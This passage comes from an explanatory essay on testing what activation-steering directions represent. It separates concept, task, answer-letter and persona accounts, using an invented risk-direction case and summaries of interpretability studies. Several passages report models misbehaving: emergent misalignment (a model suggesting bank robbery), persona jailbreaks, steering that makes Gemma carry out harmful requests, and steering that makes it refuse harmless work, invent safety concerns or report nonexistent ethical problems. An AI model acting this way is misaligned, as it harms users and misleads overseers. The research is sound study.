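The natural change is the difference between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The function vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, and when scaled down to that size, they had almost no effect. Controls of equal size show that the effect in Llama depended on the vector having the right direction. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the right one, so the Qwen result does not support a claim about past tenses.

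The comparison is weaker evidence against function vectors than the ratios of 77 and 26 suggest. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from heads much later in the network than the layers where they added them, which were layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. At those layers the heads had not yet run, so the correct prompt's activation at the last token could not contain their output. That activation's failure therefore shows only that steering does not restore the natural activation at that layer, not that the vector fails to imitate what the heads write later. When they added the vector and subtracted it a few layers later, the effect disappeared, and much of it survived only if they subtracted it late in the network. This fits the possibility that the vector simply travels along the residual stream until late layers read it.

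Shih and colleagues rank three claims a researcher might make about an intervention, from weakest to strongest. The last column applies them to the invented case.

| Claim | Test | Example for the risk direction |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the output directly | Apply it at the very end of the network | The model answers "A" more often |
| Later computation responds to the edit | Apply it earlier and measure behaviour | Steering at a middle layer changes the choices |
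| The edit changes a state that the model computes from | Write a new value, vary the next step and check each result | After an edit to "B is riskier", the model answers "B" when asked for the riskier option and "A" when asked for the safer one |

If steering at a middle layer changes the answer, that supports only the claim in the middle row. In the invented case, asking for the riskier option and then for the safer one corresponds to changing the next move.

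### Reassigning the answer letters

When a task uses answer letters, researchers can change what the letters mean to test whether an effect follows the concept or the letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with NormBank, a dataset of social norms in which a behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

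The steering directions were computed from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. The activations were taken at the last token before the answer, after the model had read the options. The direction, layer and strength were then held fixed, and only the meanings of the letters were changed on new items.

The direction from "taboo" to "expected", for example, originally favours C over A. If the letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal, a direction that carries the concept should favour A over B, while one that carries the old answer should still favour C over A.

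The table gives the change in the margin, averaged over four models with seven to nine billion parameters, minus the effect of random directions of equal size. The "old letters" column measures the shift towards the letter that originally had the target meaning, and the "meaning" column measures the shift towards the letter that has it now.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Old letters | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
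| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, steering multiplied the odds of the target letter over the other by about 100. Under all five new assignments, the effect followed the old letters more than the meaning, so the first result alone was not enough to show that the direction represents social acceptability. The two effects can mix, so a value near zero in the last column does not prove that the direction carries no meaning. Researchers can estimate the share of each effect from the results of several assignments.

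Gao and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect followed the old letter more than the old row. It shrank with the new symbols, in Mistral from 4.68 to 0.97 and 0.32, so much of it depended on the literal letters A, B and C. Qwen was an exception to the main result, because its effect, averaged over these conditions, followed the meaning (2.20) more than the old letters (1.55).

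Two further tests show where the letter effect came from. When Gao and colleagues computed the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the question or the options, the letter effect fell by 98%. The meaning effect, already small, also fell, so the earlier activations did not supply a better direction for the concept. They then found the directions in activation space that most affected the model's choice of letter. The part of the steering direction along these made up 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%.

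Without steering, the models' average accuracy on the task was only 47% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%. By the earlier formula for lucky guesses, about half of their correct answers were luck, so the task would fail a strict capability gate. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pairs of items that a model got right under all six assignments, and the effect still followed the old letters more than the meaning.

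Other datasets gave mixed results. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, three models followed the old letters and Qwen followed the meaning. On judgments of actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five new letter assignments. Intervention depth may explain some of this difference. The study of actions used layers about halfway through the network for three of the four models. On NormBank, steering halfway through also followed the meaning slightly more than the old letters, and the old letters had the advantage only in later layers.

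Multiple-choice results may not carry over to written answers. Gao and colleagues tested published steering directions in two Llama 2 models. The direction for refusal produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals when the models wrote freely. The direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed the opposite pattern.

### Directions for medical concepts

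Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, report a case that fits the concept account better than the task-and-answer account. They took about 8,600 hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had labelled with diagnoses, and grouped the summaries by main diagnosis into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory disease. For each chapter, they averaged the activations of a sparse autoencoder's features over that chapter's summaries and subtracted the average over all other summaries.

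They then gave each of 11 models a note and a list of the chapters lettered A to Q, and added the direction for the right chapter at the last token. They chose the layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. They had computed the directions from the notes alone, averaging over all the tokens, so the directions could not have encoded an answer letter the way the NormBank directions did.

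The study has four controls. The researchers rebuilt the directions after randomly shuffling the chapter labels, to test whether their procedure would produce a helpful direction from any grouping of notes. They added the direction for a wrong chapter, such as respiratory disease on a note about a heart attack, to test whether any push towards medical content would help. They also added random directions of equal size and, separately, the output direction of the right letter, meaning the weights the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for that letter.

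The wrong-chapter control is especially useful for testing the task-state explanation. All 17 directions come from the same kind of text and serve the same task, so a signal for "classify this medical note" should be about equally strong in each. If only the right chapter's direction helps, the task cannot explain the difference.

On the held-out notes, the average probability of the right letter rose in all 11 models. The rise was between 0.041 and 0.078 in the five Qwen-family models and between 0.001 and 0.019 in the six Gemma-family models. For two of the Gemma-family models, the confidence interval included zero. One of the Qwen-family models, a medical model, gave the same letter for most notes and would fail a capability gate. The output direction of the right letter did not reproduce the effect, and in the model for which the study gives a figure, it was almost exactly at right angles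 to the chapter directions.

The result for random directions is weaker than it looks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the random directions' effect from the chapter direction's effect and call the remainder specific to the chapter. In one small Gemma model, the chapter direction raised the probability by only 0.006, but random directions lowered it by 0.035, so the specific effect was 0.041. Most of that figure comes from the drop caused by the random directions. In two other Gemma models, the specific effect was zero or slightly negative. The evidence for a concept is therefore much better in Qwen than in Gemma.

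The output-direction control is also too easy to pass. In a similar test by Gao and colleagues on NormBank, adding the difference between two letters' output weights produced 71% of the original letter effect, while adding the direction to which the choice of letter was most sensitive at that layer produced 194%. Later layers transform any added vector, so a vector can push the model towards a letter without resembling that letter's output weights.

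The study always assigned circulatory disease the letter H. Reassigning the letters would have been a better test, especially because the prompt printed in the study pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong diagnosis codes. For example, it lists circulatory disease with codes 460 to 519, which belong to respiratory disease. If the models saw this list, the name and the codes pointed to different letters.

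In a second experiment, without answer letters, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 held-out notes each while the researchers steered them at every token. Steering with the right chapter's direction added between 1.1 and 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred notes. Random directions did not help, and a wrong chapter's direction reduced accuracy. A push towards one letter can't explain these results, but a push towards a chapter's vocabulary could, since a model that writes "cardiac" more often will name more circulatory diagnoses. The researchers could test this by asking for something that depends on the diagnosis but doesn't use its vocabulary, such as which hospital ward should take the patient.

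### What each account predicts

The invented team has to change something about which the concept, task and answer accounts make different predictions. In the table, the direction marks the task of choosing between gambles according to the task account, and prepares the answer "A" according to the answer account.

| Change | If it carries risk | If it marks the task | If it prepares "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
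| List the safer option second | The model chooses B more often | The model chooses B more often | The model chooses A more often |
| Ask how risky one option is, from 1 to 10 | The rating rises | The rating stays the same, or the model makes a choice instead | The rating stays the same |
| Ask an A-or-B question unrelated to risk | Little change | The model may treat it as a gamble | The model chooses A more often |
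| Steer with a direction from choices that differ in delay, not risk | No shift towards the safer option | About the same effect as the risk direction | The same effect, if that direction also prepares "A" |

Moving the safer option tests whether the signal reflects the answer the model is about to give, but it cannot separate risk from the task. The same-answer control in the attention-head study served a similar purpose for patches. The rating question does separate risk from the task, because it keeps the concept and changes the task. The direction from choices about delay keeps the task and changes the concept. The team should match the answers in the delay prompts to those in the risk prompts, so that the two sets don't differ in the letter the model is preparing to give.

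The results may fall between these predictions, as they did for Qwen on NormBank, where one direction had both a meaning effect and a letter effect. In that case the team should report the size of each effect instead of choosing one label.

The model also has to understand each new version of the task. In the tests that varied symbols and row order, Gao and colleagues asked the model nine questions about what the symbols meant, and kept a new assignment of symbols only if the model answered at least eight correctly. Of 72 combinations of model, assignment and symbols, 62 passed. Without this check, an effect that stays with the old letters could occur because the model had not learned the new ones.

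## Is the signal the concept, or the persona the model has adopted?

Even if tests rule out that the risk direction is a task or answer signal, it could still represent a persona. If steering makes the model adopt the persona of a cautious adviser, the model will pick the safer option whether it is listed first or second, and will also describe gambles as riskier than it would under another persona.

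A persona is a character whose words a model produces, such as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a villain. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make them play other characters. The persona explanation is most plausible when one direction shifts many traits at once, and several studies have found such directions.

### Directions that change a whole character

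Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for single traits, such as evil and sycophancy, and used these "persona vectors" to predict and steer behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in each role. A language model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a vector for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation when the model answered as itself minus the average of the role vectors.

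The axis closely matches the direction along which the role vectors vary most. Consultants and reviewers lie at one end of that direction, and bards and ghosts at the other. The roles fall in much the same order in all three models.

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on a role completely. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered Qwen. After steering, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Without steering, jailbreaks that assign a persona worked 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced the harmful answers to these jailbreaks.

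The same direction changed several traits in base models, which have had no training as assistants. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B complete "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the Assistant end made the speaker in these completions more often a therapist or consultant and less often someone with a religious calling. The speaker was also more agreeable, less outgoing and less anxious.

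To keep models from drifting away from the Assistant, the researchers also developed activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for how far the activation h extends along the axis v:

h_new = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, v has length one and h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the reading up to 5. If h·v is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and τ using the same kinds of scores, so the true reduction may be smaller.

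A model's position on the axis does not identify which character it has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but prompting the model to play a demon led to more harmful answers.

An OpenAI study also found a persona, this time while investigating emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, can begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

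To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after the fine-tuning and picked 1,000 candidates. They then steered GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, so incoherence is unlikely to explain the result.

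They ranked the features, steered with them and scored the answers on the same 44 prompts, so leakage may have somewhat inflated the measured effect. However, the feature worked across models trained on different kinds of bad advice, which is reassuring.

The evidence that the feature encodes a character is weaker. Wang and colleagues named the feature based on the texts that activate it most, and a feature that encodes a general tendency towards harmful content could produce the same steering results. There is some support for a character in the reasoning model o3-mini. After the researchers rewarded it for bad answers, references to playing a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

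### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of why such directions exist. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by and about many people, which requires it to simulate their beliefs, goals and habits. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. According to the theory, much of an AI assistant's behaviour follows from this character's traits.

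This would explain emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The theory also explains why the effect goes away when the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then just following instructions and no longer evidence of malice.

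The theory predicts that intervening on a direction linked to a trait in text about other people will produce that trait in the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which intervening on features active on text where people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic made the Assistant behave the same way. The theory also seems to imply that strengthening one trait should strengthen others that usually accompany it in people. If the risk direction makes the model play a cautious adviser, the model should also hedge more and perhaps become more formal, even when nobody has asked about risk.

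The theory is hard to refute unless the researcher names those other traits in advance, because almost any set of changes will fit some character. Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour is evidence for their model. They also leave open how complete the model is, and in particular whether an AI assistant has goals that do not belong to the Assistant character.

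### A worked case: preferences under different personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of how favourable a task is to the model, and tested whether different personas share it. They call such a signal evaluative. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had the models choose which one to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is a number chosen so that the task with the higher utility tends to win. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation x at the token that ends the user's message:

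predicted utility = w·x + b

The probe's weights w are the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of training entirely, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. A probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into vectors, did worse in every case. The preference vector therefore seems to contain more than a description of the task.

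The persona test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For each request, Gilg and colleagues wrote a reply that carried it out, placed the reply in the model's turn and read the probe at the end of the reply. They did this with the default Assistant and with a prompt telling the model it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty. The table gives the average probe score for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones.

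| Probe | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's score changed sign, as expected if the vector tracks what the current character favours. As a control, the researchers used the persona of Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The gap shrank but did not flip, so adding a persona is not enough by itself to reverse it.

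However, the text encoder's gap also shrank by about two thirds under the evil persona, so the wording of the conversation could account for part of the change. The flip appeared in only one of four settings. The gap narrowed without changing sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

Smaller edits give cleaner evidence. In one experiment, the researchers changed one sentence, such as "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI", in a ten-sentence biography and compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks. The score for the task matching the edit shifted the most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

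To steer Gemma, they added the preference vector at layer 23 to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. They tested each pair of tasks in both orders. As the steering strength went from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

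The same vector, learned from the default Assistant, also steered the model's choices under six persona prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. On average, steering raised the chance of choosing the steered task from 0.05 to 0.95.

The probe carried over less well than the steering did. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, while the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, but it shows that the probe was picking up more than the Assistant's own preferences. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one of the six personas and applied it to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being played, and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. The personas therefore share some of the signal, but much of what each probe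 picks up is specific to the persona it was trained on.

### Does the vector track obedience to the persona prompt?

A sceptic could say that the vector measures how well an action complies with the persona prompt. Harmful tasks would then score highly under the evil persona because cruelty complies with that prompt. Gilg and colleagues give six arguments of widely varying strength against this reading.

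The most convincing evidence comes from steering. When the researchers added the vector to a harmless task and subtracted it from a harmful one, the evil persona chose the harmless task. If the vector increased obedience to the prompt, adding it anywhere should have pushed the persona towards harmful tasks. Steering also counts against the broader explanation that the vector changes the model's character. When both tasks are harmless, the model still chooses whichever one the researchers steered towards, and it is hard to see what change of character would produce that.

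Gilg and colleagues also tested 11 characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, which needed no persona prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted each character's preferences better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. For a character trained to hide malice, the correlation with its preferences was 0.25 for the probe and −0.14 for the utilities. They picked the best layer for each character, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it is.

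Other prompts gave the model conflicting tastes, such as loving mathematics and finding cheese tedious, and were paired with mathematics problems about cheese. The probe's scores correlated with the resulting changes in the model's choices at 0.88. Obedience alone cannot settle these choices, because the prompt does not say which taste should take priority. It still has some role, because both tastes come from the prompt.

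The argument from the position of the prompt is weaker. When the researchers moved the evil persona prompt to an earlier message, steering still worked almost as well (from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94). A model can obey an instruction from an earlier message, so this mostly shows that the effect does not depend on where the prompt is. The researchers also trained the probe without a persona prompt, but they concede that this is only a reason to doubt the obedience explanation, not a test of it.

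The last argument is that steering also changes the default Assistant, which has no persona prompt to obey. Subtracting the vector at every token made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns, and adding it made Gemma reject work as beneath it. Both look like changes of character, though neither is obedience. Adding the vector at every token also raised the share of harmful requests Gemma carried out from 0% to 65%. It made answers more evil under the evil persona, but the default Assistant's answers stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale. The evidence for a preference signal is therefore much stronger when steering is limited to the tokens of one task than when it is applied to every token.

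Gilg and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every alternative explanation. A vector that marked one task as more prominent, or as the one to pick, could also produce the steering results. But that would not as easily explain why the same probe separates true statements from false ones when the model has nothing to choose between.

### What the preference study leaves open

The steering result comes only from Gemma. In Qwen, where the probe predicted utilities even better, steering at the best of six layers moved the chance of choosing the steered task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering raised this to 0.17 at most. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, so it could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as Gemma's.

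Transfer also nearly vanished when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist. The default Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Perhaps training builds a new set of preferences while a prompt reuses the old ones. But the prompted personas were tested in Gemma, so the difference could also come from the model. The probe did transfer for the trained characters in Llama, which suggests that training alone doesn't fully explain the difference.

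Some tasks were used both to choose the steering layer and to measure the effect. Of the 150 test pairs, two were identical to pairs used to choose the layer, and 38 contained a task from that set. The researchers also chose the range of steering strengths after looking at the results. This kind of leakage can inflate a small effect, but it could hardly produce a change from 0.01 to 0.99.

Gemma's ordinary choices do not seem to depend on the vector, which is a more serious gap for any claim about what drives them. When the researchers removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. They accept that other directions carry preferences too, and claim only that this one exists. The control is puzzling, since removing a random direction changed 4% to 25% of the choices. A random direction should carry only a tiny part of the activation, so one would expect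 removing it to change fewer choices than removing the preference vector, or at least no more.

### When a role-play reverses the effect

A conversation can change a model's persona gradually, even when no prompt names a character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects what a direction represents. They trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. Its training data included prompts telling the model that it was "opposite day", so that the classifier would not just learn which answer the model was about to give.

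They then asked the questions after a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The classifier still scored true answers higher on general science questions, but it now scored false answers higher on questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in the same way. It answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none after it.

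The role seems to matter more than the topic. In an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores moved much less after a story about a conscious language model that the user had explicitly requested as fiction.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model, using a different direction that predicts whether it is about to answer "yes" or "no". With no earlier conversation, steering pushed the answers to the chakra questions towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed them towards "no". After a conversation about consciousness, it had the expected effect.

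This reversal shows that the sign of a steering effect measured on short prompts may not hold later in a conversation. It doesn't show that the truth signal causes anything, because it happened in only one of two conversations and the direction concerns the coming answer, not truth.

The invented team could run into this by accident. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant persona when users asked for help with code, but drifted from it when users described emotional distress or pressed the model about its nature. If the team's medical prompts come from frightened patients and its financial prompts from accountants, a difference between the two topics may be a difference in persona.

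### Similar activations, different characters on the page

*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why researchers cannot settle this question just by reading the persona directly from the activations. As a transformer processes text, its attention heads store two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache, and look them up when they process later tokens.

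Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to answer as Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse, and asked why a sourdough starter had died. While the model wrote, they replaced parts of its cache with the cache from a run in which it answered as Priya, an anxious novice programmer. They measured how much closer the activation at layer 28 was to Priya's average than to the nurse's, and counted words typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no". They also measured repetition by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, where a lower ratio means more repetition.

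| Layers replaced | Closeness to Priya at layer 28 | Priya's words per 100 | Different words ÷ all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9 to 20 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21 to 31 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

The last three rows have nearly the same internal reading, but their texts differ a lot. Replacing the middle layers gave fairly varied text in Priya's manner, while replacing the late layers gave very repetitive text.

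The copied cache also contained what Priya had already said, which could have caused the shift by itself. As a control, the researchers built both caches from the same generated words and changed only the persona prompt. Replacing the middle layers then moved the reading to 3.60, almost as far as before. Replacing all the layers moved it to 2.83, but the text had only 3.3 of Priya's words per hundred.

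The study used one model, one pair of characters, one question and ten answers per condition. Hesitations count as signs of Priya, so a model that is breaking down may score as more like her. Sun and colleagues therefore don't claim to have controlled the persona. Even so, anyone who holds a persona reading constant should check the model's text before assuming that the character is constant too.

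### Separating the concept from the character

The invented team can vary risk and persona independently. It writes one prompt for a cautious adviser and another for a thrill-seeker, and gives both the same risky and safe options. Before looking inside the model, the team has to check that the characters behave as intended. The thrill-seeker should take more gambles than the adviser, and both should still be able to say which option is riskier. The check is needed because models don't always adopt the persona they are given. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona and asked it about the meaning of life without steering, it replied that it was a harmless AI assistant instead of playing the part.

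The team then reads the activations along the risk direction while the model processes each option. The table gives invented readings for three things the direction could track.

| What the direction tracks | Adviser, risky option | Adviser, safe option | Thrill-seeker, risky option | Thrill-seeker, safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How risky the option is | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Whether the character is cautious | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
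| How bad the option is for this character | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The effect of risk is the reading for the risky option minus the reading for the safe one, averaged over the two characters. It is 2 in the top row and 0 in the others. The effect of persona is the adviser's reading minus the thrill-seeker's, averaged over the two options, and it is 2 only in the middle row. The interaction measures how far the effect of risk depends on the character:

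interaction = (adviser, risky − adviser, safe) − (thrill-seeker, risky − thrill-seeker, safe)

It is 4 in the bottom row and 0 in the others. The same arithmetic for the evil-persona experiment, with harm in place of risk, gives the preference vector an interaction of −5.67 and an average effect of harm of −1.69. For the text encoder, the figures are −2.22 and −2.12. The preference vector's response to harm therefore depends mostly on the character, while the text encoder has a fixed negative response to harmful content about as large as its interaction.

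Steering should give a matching result when the team adds the direction only at the tokens of one option. If the direction represents risk, the adviser should become less likely to choose that option and the thrill-seeker more likely. If it represents how bad the option is for the current character, both should become less likely to choose it. If it selects a cautious character, both should become more cautious, whichever option the team steers.

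Gilg and colleagues used a similar control for location. They gave Gemma long business requests and steered the passage that could raise an ethical problem. When that passage was harmless, subtracting the preference vector there made the model report a nonexistent problem in 49% of cases, compared with 2% when they subtracted it from a neutral passage of similar length. A general change of character should have had about the same effect in both places.

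The team should also measure traits that should not depend on risk. It might ask the model for a poem or a recipe, with and without steering, score the answers for formality, hedging and length, and compare the changes with those the persona prompt produces. Suppose that telling the model to be a cautious adviser raises the share of safe choices by 20 points and the share of hedged recipes by 30. If steering also raises safe choices by 20 points but hedged recipes by only 2, the persona explanation becomes much less plausible. If hedged recipes rise by 28 points, steering has probably induced most of the persona. Warnings about danger are a poor choice of trait, because a model that represents an option as riskier may well warn about it even without adopting a persona.

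Finally, the team can try to prevent the persona from shifting by holding the reading along the Assistant Axis at its unsteered value while adding the risk direction. If the choices still change, the effect does not depend on movement along that axis. But the model could still switch between characters equally far from the Assistant, such as the angel and the demon, so this check can't replace measuring other traits.

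### When both accounts are true

Both accounts could be true. An adviser and a thrill-seeker both need to know which option is riskier, and a model could compute this once and use it differently for each character. Changing either the risk signal or the persona would then change the choice. The persona selection model is compatible with this, since Marks and colleagues argue that a model uses the same concepts for the Assistant as for other characters.

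The preference study offers partial support. One vector steered all six prompted personas, although their preferences differed. When Gilg and colleagues drew the 2,000 training tasks from four personas instead of one, the probe's average correlation with a new persona's preferences rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Mixing personas seems to help a probe capture what they have in common. The invented team could likewise build its risk direction from several characters and test it on one left out of the training set.

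If the two personas share the signal but it affects their behaviour differently, the claim "the representation of risk makes the model cautious" is true for the adviser but not for the thrill-seeker. The average effect across the two could even be zero, so the team should report the effect separately for each persona it tested.

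## How should a full test be run, and what do its outcomes mean?

The hypothetical team can now combine the separate checks into one experiment to test whether its risk direction represents how risky an option is, and whether the model uses that information to choose. All the numbers about this team and its model are invented.

### The gate and the written plan

The team writes eight tasks that it did not use to build the direction, such as choosing between medical treatments, job offers or routes up a mountain. The model plays a cautious adviser in half of the prompts and a thrill-seeker in the other half. Both characters have to pass a behavioural test before the team steers them. When two options are equally good on average, the adviser should prefer the less risky one and the thrill-seeker the riskier one. The adviser does so on 180 of 200 separately written prompts and the thrill-seeker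 on 176. The lower ends of the 95% intervals are 85% and 83%, both above the 80% threshold, so both characters pass.

The team then settles every choice that could affect the result. In the table, the concept effect is the part of a change in behaviour that follows the safer option, regardless of its letter.

| Item | What the team fixes |
|---|---|
| Site | Layer 18, at the tokens that describe the riskier option |
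| Direction | The risk direction built from five earlier topics |
| Strength | Twice the standard deviation along the direction on each task's ordinary prompts |
| Measure | Change in the share of safe choices |
| Control | 20 random directions of the same length |
| Pass mark, adviser | Average concept effect of +15 points or more |
| Pass mark, thrill-seeker | Average concept effect of −10 points or lower |
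| Pass mark, both | At least 10 points away from the random directions' average, with a 95% interval across tasks that excludes zero |

The two pass marks have opposite signs because making the riskier option seem riskier still should put off the adviser and attract the thrill-seeker.

The team preregisters this plan by posting it in a public, time-stamped record before running the test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that this prevents researchers from quietly substituting a weaker claim when the original misses a numerical threshold set beforehand. Preregistration also prevents them from picking a favourable analysis, which circuit research leaves a lot of room to do. Mahale had committed to calling the evidence unstable if more than 20% of circuit pairs led to different conclusions, and 73% did.

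A plan can also include the wording of the conclusions. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a study from outside interpretability, the researchers fixed in advance the sentence they would publish under each possible verdict, and the verdict was "not supported". Analyses added later are still worth reporting if the team labels them as later additions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks each of its analyses as preregistered, exploratory or a pilot, among other labels. In one preregistered analysis, the gain was 6.4 points, below the pass mark of 8.25, and the study records the outcome as "unclear". A preregistered pass mark can still be too easy to meet, so readers have to judge it for themselves.

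### How much follows the concept and how much the letter

The team runs every task with two answer codings, one where "A" is the safer option and one where "B" is. It lists "B" before "A" half of the time, so that a preference for the first option is not mistaken for a preference for a letter.

For the adviser, steering raises safe choices by 30 points when "A" is safer and by 10 points when "B" is safer. Let c be the concept effect and l the push towards the letter "A". When "A" is safer, both raise the share of safe choices. When "B" is safer, the push towards "A" lowers it:

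c + l = 30

c − l = 10

Adding the two lines gives 2c = 40, so c = 20 points are due to the concept and l = 10 points are due to the letter. The random directions change the share by only 1 point on average, so the adviser's result meets the size requirements. If the team had used only the first coding, it would have reported a concept effect of 30 points.

This calculation assumes that the two effects add, which can fail near the ends of the scale. If the model already picks the safer option in 85% of prompts when that option is labelled "A", steering can add at most 15 points, whatever the direction represents. The margin between the two answers has no such limit, so the team should repeat the calculation with it. The two results can't test whether the effects add, because two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution. A third coding, with the options labelled "X" and "Y",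 can test this. If the extra effect is specific to the letter "A", steering should raise the rate of safer choices by about 20 points under this coding.

### One persona result that sinks the claim and one that narrows it

Risky options are bad for a cautious adviser, so the adviser's result cannot distinguish risk from how bad an option is for the current character. Testing the thrill-seeker separates the two, because risky options can be good for that character. The table shows three results the team might get.

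| Thrill-seeker's result | Change when "A" is safer | Change when "B" is safer | Concept effect | Letter effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | −8 | −28 | −18 | +10 |
| Narrows the claim | +11 | −9 | +1 | +10 |
| Sinks the claim | +29 | +9 | +19 | +10 |

A concept effect of +19 would refute the claim that the direction represents risk, even though the adviser met every pass mark. The thrill-seeker passed the gate by preferring risk, yet it avoids the steered option just as the adviser does. The direction may represent how bad an option is for the character, or it may make the thrill-seeker cautious. The team can distinguish these explanations by steering at the safer option's tokens, since only a change of character would still increase safe choices.

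A concept effect of +1 is harder to interpret. The thrill-seeker's choices depend on risk, as the gate showed, but this direction does not change them. The team then needs to ask both characters how risky the steered option is. If both give higher ratings after steering, the direction seems to carry information about risk for both, but the team can claim only that the model uses it to choose when it plays a cautious adviser. If the thrill-seeker's ratings don't rise, the team has no evidence that the direction means anything for that character.

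### What counts as one observation

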